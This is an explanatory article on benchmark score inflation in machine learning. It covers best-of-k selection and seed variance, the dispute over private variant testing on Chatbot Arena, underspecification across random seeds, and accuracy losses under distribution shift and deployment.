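| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 points | 0.09 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.51 |

The first few variants add the most. Going from 10 to 100 adds less than going from 1 to 10.

Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 different seeds. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 points, so by the formula, the best seed should score about 0.25 points above the average, and it actually scored 0.26 points above.

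The last column of the table covers variants that share some of their luck. Two versions of a model that answer the same test questions tend to get the same ones right, so a lucky set of questions helps both. If the noise of any two variants has a correlation of *ρ*, we can write the score of variant *v* as

*S<sub>v</sub>* = *μ* + *σ*(√*ρ* *Z* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ε<sub>v</sub>*)

where *Z* is the luck that all the variants share, *ε<sub>v</sub>* is the luck of one variant, and both are standard normal. Picking the best variant can't change *Z*, which averages zero. Only the last term contributes to the inflation, so the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *ρ*). For *ρ* = 0.9 that factor is 0.32.

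In practice the variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of *τ* and the noise is independent, the best measured score is on average *m<sub>k</sub>*√(*τ*² + *σ*²) above the family's average, and a share *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) of this gain would remain in a new measurement. With *τ* and *σ* both at 0.5 points, the best of ten variants appears to be 1.09 points above average, but half of that gain is due to noise.

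### Luck in seeds, data splits and tuning

The right value for *σ* depends on which sources of randomness we count. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues measured several of them on five tasks: classifying images, outlining objects in images, two text tasks with the early language model BERT, and predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They varied one source at a time, using 200 seeds for each.

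Redrawing the split between training and test data changed scores the most. Varying the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as varying the order of the training examples. Many papers report at most the spread of scores over seeds, which leaves out the largest source of random variation.

Much of the effect of the split comes from the limited size of the test set. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, its measured accuracy on *n* independent examples has a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). For a model with 70% accuracy, this is 2.6 percentage points with 300 examples and 0.46 with 10,000. The formula agreed reasonably well with the spread Bouthillier and colleagues measured on their three classification tasks.

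They also repeated the hyperparameter search, running 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials with each of three search methods. On average, the choice of settings added about as much variance as the initial weights did. The total variance was about as large as the typical improvement published on these tasks.

Averaging over more seeds helps less than one might expect. If *V* is the variance of one run and *ρ* is now the correlation between runs, the average of *k* runs has a variance of

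*V*/*k* + *ρV*(*k* − 1)/*k*

which never falls below *ρV*. Shared luck therefore reduces the inflation from picking the best run, but it also limits what we gain from averaging. When the group varied only the initial weights, even a long series of runs was at best about as informative as two complete repetitions with new data splits and new tuning. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search worked much better on most tasks, and took 21 hours for 100 runs, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the search every time.

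Bouthillier and colleagues used the measured variances to simulate comparisons between two methods. Someone who compared a single run of each would wrongly declare an improvement about 10% of the time and miss a real one about 75% of the time. Counting how often one method beat the other over 50 runs brought these error rates to about 5% and 30%. The networks in the study are old and small by today's standards, but a leaderboard that ranks models by one run each still relies on single-run comparisons.

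### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by votes. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry gives every model a strength *β*, such that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*β<sub>j</sub>* − *β<sub>i</sub>*</sup>)

Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like chess Elo ratings. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

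Arena also lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. To count these models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 in which they asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify themselves. Meta's private scores are unknown, so outsiders can't calculate how much it gained by selection.

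To estimate the possible gain, the group simulated variants with an average true score of 1200 and recorded the best score among them. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. The scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first result and 27 to produce the second, by the best-of-*k* formula. The simulated gain therefore depends mostly on how much variation the researchers put in.

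They also ran two live tests in March 2025. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The confidence intervals extended roughly 20 to 30 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the gap between the identical models is 1.1 times its standard error, which is common by chance. The gap between the different versions is 2.2 times its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

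### Arena's reply

Arena's operators objected that the variance in the simulation was arbitrary and that the scores of the two identical models had overlapping intervals. They estimate that testing 50 variants raises the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades as new votes arrive.

A short calculation supports Arena's figure of 11 points as an estimate of luck. A score based on *n* votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength has a standard deviation of about 347/√*n* Arena points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. Each variant collects its own votes, so we can treat the noise as independent. The best of 50 equally strong variants would then score about 14 points too high after 3,000 votes each, close to Arena's figure, and about 25 points too high after 1,000.

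The two sides are partly measuring different things. The simulated variants differ in true strength, so some of the simulated gain reflects a real preference that would persist with new voters, while Arena's 11 points come from luck alone. The operators argue that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the answers that win votes on Arena are also better elsewhere, but the Llama 4 release gives some reason to doubt this. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the publicly available version as a separate entry.

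Even a real gain can mislead someone who uses the leaderboard to compare companies or training methods. If one company chooses among 27 variants and another submits its only model, the leaderboard may rank the two models correctly but give little evidence of which company has the better method.

They also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that benefited a few large companies. The operators answer that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every developer could submit variants as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors work. But they also promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the published rules had been unclear on this point. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes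 on the board and Arena, according to its *FAQ*, sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses.

### What Arena has changed

Arena has tightened some of its rules, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records the main change on September 18, 2025. If a developer tests a model anonymously and then releases it, Arena now marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The operators had originally promised this label only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, and had set the requirement at 2,000 new votes. The new rule covers more models, but the announcement includes no vote threshold.

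New votes gradually reduce the part of the winning variant's score that came from luck. Suppose 27 equally strong variants collect 1,000 votes each. The winner's score starts about 22 points too high, and the excess falls to about 7 points if Arena pools those votes with 2,000 new ones. New votes would never remove an advantage that comes from choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters.

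Other changes make the board easier to check. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since replaced, introduced a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard from July 1, 2025. In the version dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena commits only to releasing a fraction of its data. But that version addresses the Llama 4 problem for models that appear on the board before their official release by requiring the developer to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

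Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow private selection. Developers can test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. The rules set no fixed limit on the number of variants and don't require anyone to disclose that number. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and for disclosure of the number tested. They also wanted every score to stay public.

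### How many hidden variants can a lead withstand?

Nobody can simply subtract the inflation from a published score without knowing the number of hidden variants. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate the largest number of hidden variants for which a model's published lead over a competitor would still be statistically convincing.

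They start from the lead divided by its standard error, *z*. With no selection, *z* must exceed 1.645 for a 5% risk of a false claim. With *k* hidden variants, they assume the worst case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. The probability that the best variant's lead exceeds *z* by luck is then

1 − E[Φ((*z* − √*r* *H*)/√(1 − *r*))<sup>*k*</sup>]

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, *H* is the luck that all the leads share, E is the average over *H*, and *r* is the correlation between the leads. This is the best-of-*k* formula averaged over *H*. The leads are correlated even if the variants' scores are independent, because each lead is a variant's score minus the same competitor's score.

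For 27 hidden variants, and a typical correlation of 0.5 between a variant and its competitor, the required *z* is:

| Correlation between variants | Required *z* |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 |
| No assumption | 2.90 |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk of a false claim by the number of variants. This always keeps the overall risk within the permitted level, but it is often stricter than necessary.

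The correlation is hard to estimate even when all the variants are available. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and scored each by its average accuracy on two tests: MMLU, with 14,042 questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K, with 1,319 mathematics problems. When the questions were pooled, the typical correlation between versions was 0.90. But the final score weights both tests equally, and the smaller test is much noisier, so GSM8K accounted for about 91% of the score's variance. The versions agreed less on those problems, and the correlation between their final scores was only 0.46.

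That figure assumes that luck comes from the choice of individual questions. When Yang and Chen instead treated the choice of MMLU subjects as the source of luck, the correlation rose to 0.92. In the earlier example with ten variants and 0.5 points of noise, inflation would be 0.57 points at a correlation of 0.46 and 0.22 points at 0.92. Yang and Chen found correlations close to zero between models from the same company on Arena, where models collect separate votes. Each hidden variant therefore adds more inflation there than on a leaderboard where all models answer the same questions.

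### The audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied the method to the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a retired Hugging Face board that ranked models by their average accuracy on six tests. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the next-ranked model from a different developer. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be convincing even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The median *z* was 0.17, and two equally good models would show a lead at least that large in the same direction about 43% of the time.

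Hidden selection could therefore change the verdict on only three claims, those of the top three models. To test them, Yang and Chen assumed 27 hidden variants, a number borrowed from Meta's tests on Arena:

- The first-ranked model had a *z* of 2.61. Its lead could withstand 17 hidden variants if their correlation was at least 0.56, and 165 if it was at least 0.86. Allowing for errors in the other estimated quantities reduced these numbers to 8 and 30.
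- The second-ranked model had a *z* of 3.26, enough to pass the Bonferroni correction for 27 variants.
- The third-ranked model had a *z* of 1.81 and lost support with as few as three variants.

Multiple submissions appear common in the public submission history, which lists 10,019 submissions from 1,663 organizations, an average of six each. Of these organizations, 3.2% submitted at least 27 models. The totals include unrelated models, so they can't be used to tell how many variants a developer tried for any one entry. Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboard operators ask developers for the number of candidates and for a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any benchmark results. The record matters because the method does not cover developers who use the scores to design further variants and so gradually overfit to the test.

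The audit provides no evidence that any developer on the board concealed anything. It shows that the tests were too small to tell apart the models in each of the 391 pairs, not that those models were equally good. Models further apart in the ranking can still differ clearly. If every model led the next by 0.17 standard errors, two models a hundred ranks apart would differ by 17 standard errors. If 101 equally good models were ranked by luck alone, the first and last would be only about 3.6 standard errors apart.

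## Do networks with the same test score behave the same on other data?

Networks with the same test score often behave differently on other data. Two networks can get the same share of test images right while relying on different features of those images. If a feature that only one of them relies on stops predicting the label in new data, that network loses accuracy while the other keeps it. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks with equal test scores but different behavior on other data.

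### Two features that predict the same label

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, give the example of photographs in which birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities. A network can label them correctly from either the object's shape or the background. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be 1 for a bird's shape and −1 for a car's, and let *x*<sub>2</sub> be 1 for a natural background and −1 for a city. A tiny network with weights *a* and *b* computes

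*z* = *ax*<sub>1</sub> + *bx*<sub>2</sub>

and answers "bird" if *z* is positive. In the training photos *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are always equal, so only the sum *a* + *b* affects the output. Weights of 3 and 1 give exactly the same outputs as weights of 1 and 3. For a bird in a city street, however, *z* is *a* − *b*. The first network gets 2 and answers correctly, while the second gets −2 and answers "car".

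Suppose every training photo shows either a bird in nature or a car in a city, and one network learns to identify the object while a second learns to identify the background. Both score 100% on test photos from the same source, and a larger test set from that source would not show a difference between them. If 10% of the photos in actual use show a bird in a city or a car in nature, the second network's accuracy drops to 90%.

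Training doesn't favor either solution. The loss has the same gradient with respect to *a* and *b*, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step, and *a* − *b* keeps its random starting value. The seed therefore determines which network we get. Weight decay would shrink the difference without changing its sign.

Real training data usually include some exceptions, but they may be too rare to affect test accuracy noticeably. If the background suggests the wrong label for one photo in 1,000, a network that relies on it loses 0.1 percentage points of test accuracy, which is no more than the standard deviation Wightman and colleagues found between ResNet-50 training runs with different seeds.

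The problem is different when the task changes between training and use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a classifier for skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the photos don't show. In that case, a network that ignored the ink would score worse on the test, so every network with the best possible test score would use the marks and do worse when they disappeared. In the bird example, by contrast, a network that relies on shape scores just as well on the test.

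Retraining with new seeds helps tell the two problems apart. If some runs fail on the new data and others don't, the procedure is underspecified. If all runs fail equally, the task may have changed, or every run may have relied on the easier feature. Teney and colleagues trained several networks together, with a penalty that forced them to respond to different features, and found useful features that networks trained in the ordinary way did not use.

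### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues did the founding study of underspecification in deep learning. They retrained each network several times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the test scores were nearly equal. Then they ran stress tests, which evaluate a network on data chosen to probe a particular behavior, and checked whether these scores varied more than the test scores.

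Their image classifiers were 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. The BiT copies shared their pretraining and differed only in the seed and initialization of the fine-tuning stage. One stress test, ImageNet-C, corrupts the ImageNet validation images, here at the strongest level. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. These are the average accuracies, with standard deviations in percentage points:

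| Images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 scores varied over 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies were about 11 points apart. The test used 50,000 images, so sampling error has a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points, which is too small to explain this difference. The spread depended heavily on how the images were changed, and it was small for changes in brightness.

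The group also pretrained the language model BERT with five seeds, then fine-tuned each version with 20 more to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 networks scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test measured how strongly a network's choices correlated with the share of women in each occupation, instead of following the clues in the sentence. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research had found 0.31 to 0.55 across models of different types, so changing the seed mattered about as much as changing the type of model.

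Researchers trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury from hospital patient records, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, an architecture hyperparameter. The networks scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the main measure. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that aren't needed for the diagnosis, the scores fell and varied more. On the altered data, two networks that differed only in their seed mostly changed their decisions for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a network trained without the time of day scored just as well on ordinary data, so this information wasn't necessary for that score.

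The evidence from medical images is less consistent. Ten networks that detect eye disease varied more on photos from a camera they had not seen in training, and a statistical test suggests that the smaller number of photos doesn't explain this (*p* = 0.007). A classifier of skin conditions showed unusual variation on only one of the four skin types tested (*p* = 0.03). Across four tests, at least one result that extreme would turn up by chance about 11% of the time.

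A network's result on one stress test is often a poor guide to its result on another. The group fine-tuned the same BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. It then tested the models on sentences with misspellings, added negations, misleading word overlap and other difficulties. Apart from pairs of tests that target the same weakness, the rank correlations between results on different tests ran from about −0.3 to 0.5, and most were near zero. No single seed was therefore robust across the tests.

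Test accuracy also predicted most stress-test results poorly, partly because the 100 networks had almost equal test scores and the remaining differences were largely noise. The weak correlations between stress tests are better evidence because those scores varied much more.

### One architecture, 56 recipes

D'Amour and colleagues suspected that changing the learning rate, batch size and other hyperparameters would reveal more variety than changing the seed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. It tested how well each could help detect unfamiliar inputs, such as images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

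A detector computes a familiarity score from the trained network's outputs or internal signals. The usual measure of a detector's performance, AUROC, is the probability that it scores a random familiar image higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 50% is chance. Krumpl and colleagues averaged AUROC over 21 detectors and eight sets of unfamiliar images.

Up to the 76.19% accuracy of the original recipe, more accurate networks tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the networks in this range had gone through adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images and often lowers accuracy. Above 76.19% the correlation was −0.08, so further gains in accuracy brought no improvement in detection on average. Individual recipes could differ a great deal:

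| Recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (automatically chosen image changes) | 77.52% | 89.54% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| An improved modern recipe | 80.14% | 84.65% |
| Another improved modern recipe | 80.15% | 75.69% |

The last two networks had the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.71 points for one and 43.78 for the other. Measuring this gap on the same test data would have distinguished them.

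The best detector also depended on the training recipe. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Several leading detectors worked best or nearly best on networks trained with the original recipe, probably because researchers had developed them on such networks. Detectors based on distances or on statistics from many layers were more stable across recipes.

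The study apparently used only one network per recipe, so some of each difference may come from the random seed. But a nine-point gap at equal accuracy is large, and the study supports the suspicion that recipes affect behavior that accuracy doesn't measure. It covers one convolutional architecture in detail and includes only a preliminary check on image transformers.

### How large a lead is convincing?

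Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how far variation between seeds raises the lead that one method needs over another in medical imaging. One of their tasks is segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or tumor and gets a score for how well its outline overlaps with the correct one. They write the standard error of the difference between methods A and B as

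SE² = (*s<sub>A</sub>*² + *s<sub>B</sub>*² − 2*rs<sub>A</sub>s<sub>B</sub>*)/*n* + *δ<sub>A</sub>*² + *δ<sub>B</sub>*²

Here *s* is how much a method's score varies from patient to patient, *r* is the correlation between the two methods' scores, *n* is the number of test patients, and *δ* is the standard deviation between seeds. The first term shrinks as the test set grows, but the seed terms don't. With the values the researchers used (*s* = 0.197, *r* = 0.67 and *δ* = 0.01), the smallest lead that keeps the risk of a false claim below 5% is:

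| Test patients | Ignoring seeds | Including seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Sanchez and colleagues conclude that one network should generally outscore another by more than 3 points to be considered better, and that a claim based on a lead of about 1 point is likely to be false however many patients are in the test. Averaging five independent runs for each score lowers the minimum lead for a very large test set from 2.3 points to about 1.0.

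The lower rows of the table may be too strict. The value of 0.01 comes from studies with at most 188 test patients, where published standard deviations ranged from 0.002 to 0.024. Sanchez and colleagues expect seeds to matter less on larger test sets. They also model variation in the reported score, whereas D'Amour and colleagues studied networks whose reported scores agree. Claims about robustness require a larger difference between networks by the same arithmetic. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2.4 points, as it is for ResNet-50 on pixelated images, one network would have to beat another by 5.6 points.

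### Can a measurement on the trained network help?

When two networks have the same test score, it may still be possible to tell from their weights which is better. Researchers have proposed many generalization measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network to predict how well it will do on new data from the same source as its training data. This should be easier than predicting how well it will do on data from a different source.

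*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) argues that many of these measures are fragile: they change greatly when a small change in training hardly affects the test error. One example is the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and combines the results. For a ResNet-50 trained with SGD on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, the path norm was around 100,000 with a small training set and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate of 0.01, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell as the training set grew. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 raised it to at least 100,000 again.

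To compare measures, Zhang and Louis took pairs of runs whose test errors were within one point of each other, and calculated the median of

|log *C*<sub>1</sub> − log *C*<sub>2</sub>|

where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the two values of the measure. They did this for three architectures and two datasets, varying the learning rate, optimizer, stopping rule and seed. Converted back from logarithms, the typical ratios between two such runs were:

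| Measure | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes, adjusted for the size of each weight | 1.09 |
| PAC-Bayes, original version | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the initial weights (spectral) | 3.9 |
| Product of the layers' weight norms | 10<sup>20</sup> |

(PAC-Bayes measures combine the size of the weights with how much random noise they can tolerate.)

If a measure changes while test error stays the same, the measure isn't necessarily at fault, because the two networks might really differ on other data. But Zhang and Louis also describe a case where the networks can't differ. In a network with normalization layers, doubling the weights before each normalization leaves the output unchanged. Over 50 such layers, it multiplies the product of the weight norms by 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Zhang and Louis prove that training such a network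 with a fixed learning rate or a suitable rising one gives the same outputs at every step, even though the weights differ in size. In their experiment, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed about the same.

The stable measures have other limitations. The number of parameters is the same for every trained copy of a network, so it can't help choose between copies. The original PAC-Bayes measure varied less than the path norm, but it gave almost the same values for handwritten digits and clothing as for the harder photos of CIFAR-10. The weight-adjusted version was steadier, though it still varied for deeper networks on FashionMNIST.

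Zhang and Louis have more success with a bound that doesn't use the trained weights. It depends on *P*, the probability that a function drawn at random from those the architecture favors fits all *n* training examples. Leaving out small terms, the test error *ε* satisfies

−log(1 − *ε*) < log(1/*P*)/(*n* − 1)

If very few of these functions fit the data, *P* is tiny and the bound is loose. For ResNet-50 on handwritten digits, the bound on the error was 10%. It rose to 17% when the researchers scrambled the pixels of every image the same way, and to 50% when they scrambled the training and test images differently. The actual error rose in the same order. However, they calculated *P* from an idealized, infinitely wide version of the network, and it is the same for every seed and optimizer. The bound can therefore show that a task is hard for an architecture, but not which trained copy is best.

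Zhang and Louis accept the objection that a useful measure should respond to the optimizer, since the optimizer affects what a network learns, as long as the measure changes when the network's predictions do. Someone could still find such a measure, but Teney and colleagues point to a more basic obstacle, which is that the right features depend on the task. Shape is the right feature for recognizing birds, while color or texture may be better for traffic signs. Even a perfect description of which features a network uses wouldn't tell us which ones will remain reliable without knowledge of the task or data from the new setting.

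### When test accuracy is still a good guide

On many kinds of new data, models with higher test accuracy also do better, and the relation is often close to linear. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained on more data have improved on many stress tests roughly in step with their test scores. In their own experiments, BiT beat ResNet-50 by 10.3 points on ImageNet and by 26.1 points on ObjectNet. Changing the seed moved either network's ObjectNet accuracy by only a fraction of a point. Even among BiT copies with nearly equal test scores, those that scored slightly higher tended to do better on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

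Whether test accuracy ranks two networks correctly depends on how far apart they are. Suppose each extra point of test accuracy brings *k* points on the new data, and seeds add independent, normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of *τ*. If one network leads by *d* points on the test, it also leads on the new data with probability

Φ(*kd* / (√2 *τ*))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The averages for ResNet-50 and BiT give a *k* of about 2.5 for ObjectNet and 3.5 for pixelated images. With ResNet-50's variation between seeds, a one-point lead on ImageNet would almost always carry over to ObjectNet, but would carry over to pixelated images only 85% of the time. A lead of 0.1 points would carry over 81% and 54% of the time. These are rough figures, because two such different networks give only a crude estimate of *k*, and the recipes that Krumpl and colleagues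 compared show that the relation can disappear for other kinds of behavior.

Underspecification matters most when the candidate networks have similar test scores, as they usually do near the end of tuning or at the top of a leaderboard. It also matters more when features that nearly always occurred together in training appear separately in the new data, as when birds are photographed in city streets. If the new images are just harder versions of the old ones, the features that helped on the test are likely to keep helping.

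A larger network doesn't reliably reduce the variation between seeds. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every corruption in the table, and its accuracy varied a third as much between seeds on pixelated images. But on images with changed contrast, it varied more than twice as much. Part of that difference may be due to ResNet-50's very low accuracy on those images, since scores close to zero have little room to vary.

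## How much accuracy is lost on new data and in deployment?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to more than half of the benchmark score, depending mostly on how much changes between the test and real use. The deployment gap measures it:

*G* = *P*<sub>deployment</sub> − *P*<sub>benchmark</sub>

Here *P* is performance, measured the same way in both places, so a negative gap is a loss.

Hyperparameters can affect both terms. Picking settings by their benchmark score inflates *P*<sub>benchmark</sub>, and some settings produce networks that perform poorly on new data, which lowers *P*<sub>deployment</sub>. But many losses would occur with any settings, for example when a patient doesn't mention a key symptom.

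### Splitting the gap into causes

To trace a gap to its causes, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, write it as a sum:

*G* = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> Γ<sub>*a*</sub>

Each Γ<sub>*a*</sub> is the change in performance when one of the benchmark's assumptions stops holding, such as the assumption that every question arrives complete. The split is approximate, because the size of each term can depend on the order in which we drop the assumptions.

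Suppose an image classifier scores 90% on its benchmark, 80% with a new camera, 85% with lower numerical precision, and 60% with both. If we change the camera first, the classifier loses 10 points from the camera and then 20 from the precision. If we change the precision first, it loses 5 points from the precision and then 25 from the camera. The total loss is 30 points either way, but the share due to each change depends on the order. Averaging over both orders, as Shapley effects do, attributes 12.5 points to precision and 17.5 to the camera. This is a reasonable way to divide the loss, but it doesn't predict the benefit of fixing one problem, since restoring the precision while keeping the new camera would gain 20 points.

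Raman's group applied the sum to a randomized trial in which people used language models for medical advice. Physicians had written the benchmark's cases, and the score is how often the answer named the right condition:

| Conditions | Correct | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's full description in one prompt | 95% | |
| Patient's own description in one prompt | 83% | −12 points |
| Conversation over several turns | 64% | −19 |
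| Real users give the final answer | 34% | −30 |

The first two losses come from differences in the conversations, so a better benchmark could reveal them. Raman and colleagues attribute the last 30 points to what people did with the models' answers, which a benchmark of conversations alone can't measure. That figure is what remained after the other two steps, so it could include other causes. Participants with a language model did no better than those without one. On a second task, choosing what to do next (such as going to hospital), the score fell less, from 56% to 44%. The researchers warn that these numbers may not apply elsewhere.

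Only the way people used the models changed from row to row, so training hyperparameters did not cause these losses. A differently trained model might still have lost less accuracy, for example by asking users about symptoms they hadn't mentioned.

### New test sets built like the old ones

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, randomly splits each contest's test data into a public and a private part, so the two barely differ. Contestants see their public scores throughout the contest and can use them to choose models and hyperparameters. Their private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. Public scores that are consistently higher than private ones are therefore a sign of overfitting to the leaderboard.

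*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 of these contests and found little overfitting. It looked most closely at the 34 that were scored by accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions. Public and private scores matched closely in all but one, whose organizers confirmed a problem with how they had split the data. Two more contests had large differences among the top 10% of submissions. One had data from only seven people, and the other had just 90 public test examples. In the remaining contests, the public and private scores of top submissions typically differed by less than one percentage point.

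The size of the test sets helps explain why. The most popular contest drew 35,247 submissions, but the public part of its test set had 249,344 examples, so random error in an accuracy score had a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points. If all the submissions had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would have scored only about 0.4 points too high. With 90 examples, the standard deviation can be over 5 points. Contestants can overfit faster than this calculation suggests, because they use each score to design the next submission, but Roelofs and colleagues found little sign that they did.

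Collecting new data introduces further differences, even when researchers follow the original procedure closely. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points across a broad range of networks. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a follow-up covering more networks, reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 of Wightman and colleagues lost 11.7 points on the new ImageNet test set, called ImageNet-V2.

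The drop in accuracy doesn't appear to come from overfitting to the original test images, although researchers had spent years choosing architectures and hyperparameters by their scores on them. With overfitting, the newest networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. New accuracy rose with old accuracy along a nearly straight line, with a slope of 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet. A network that led another by 2 points on the original CIFAR-10 test typically led by 3.4 on the new one, and the ranking of networks hardly changed. The 2019 paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder, and that networks handle even this small difference poorly.

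Both results suggest that when the test set is large, tuning on it usually accounts for a small part of the accuracy loss. They also suggest that hyperparameters chosen on the old images were still good choices for the new ones, even though every network lost accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

Natural distribution shifts are larger. The WILDS collection contains datasets where the new data come from a different source, such as satellite photos from later years or tissue images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on such data often follows a straight line too:

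*A*<sub>out</sub> ≈ *c* + *sA*<sub>in</sub>

where *A*<sub>in</sub> is in-distribution accuracy, *A*<sub>out</sub> is out-of-distribution accuracy, and *s* and *c* are constants for a given pair of datasets. This pattern, which they called accuracy on the line, held across many architectures and training hyperparameters. Where it holds, changing a hyperparameter moves a network along the line, and whatever raises ordinary validation accuracy also helps on the new data. Most of the gap then comes from the position of the line, which tuning doesn't change.

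Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested how general the pattern is. They fine-tuned over 31,000 networks from nine pretrained image architectures, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs, the alterations to training images and the amount of data. They then compared in- and out-of-distribution accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets, some of them from WILDS.

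They saw a clear rising line for only some of the pairs. In others, the networks had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, usually close to 100%, but very different accuracy on the new data, which is the underspecification described in the previous section. Sometimes every network did badly on the new data, however well it did on the original data. Other pairs showed no clear relation between the two accuracies.

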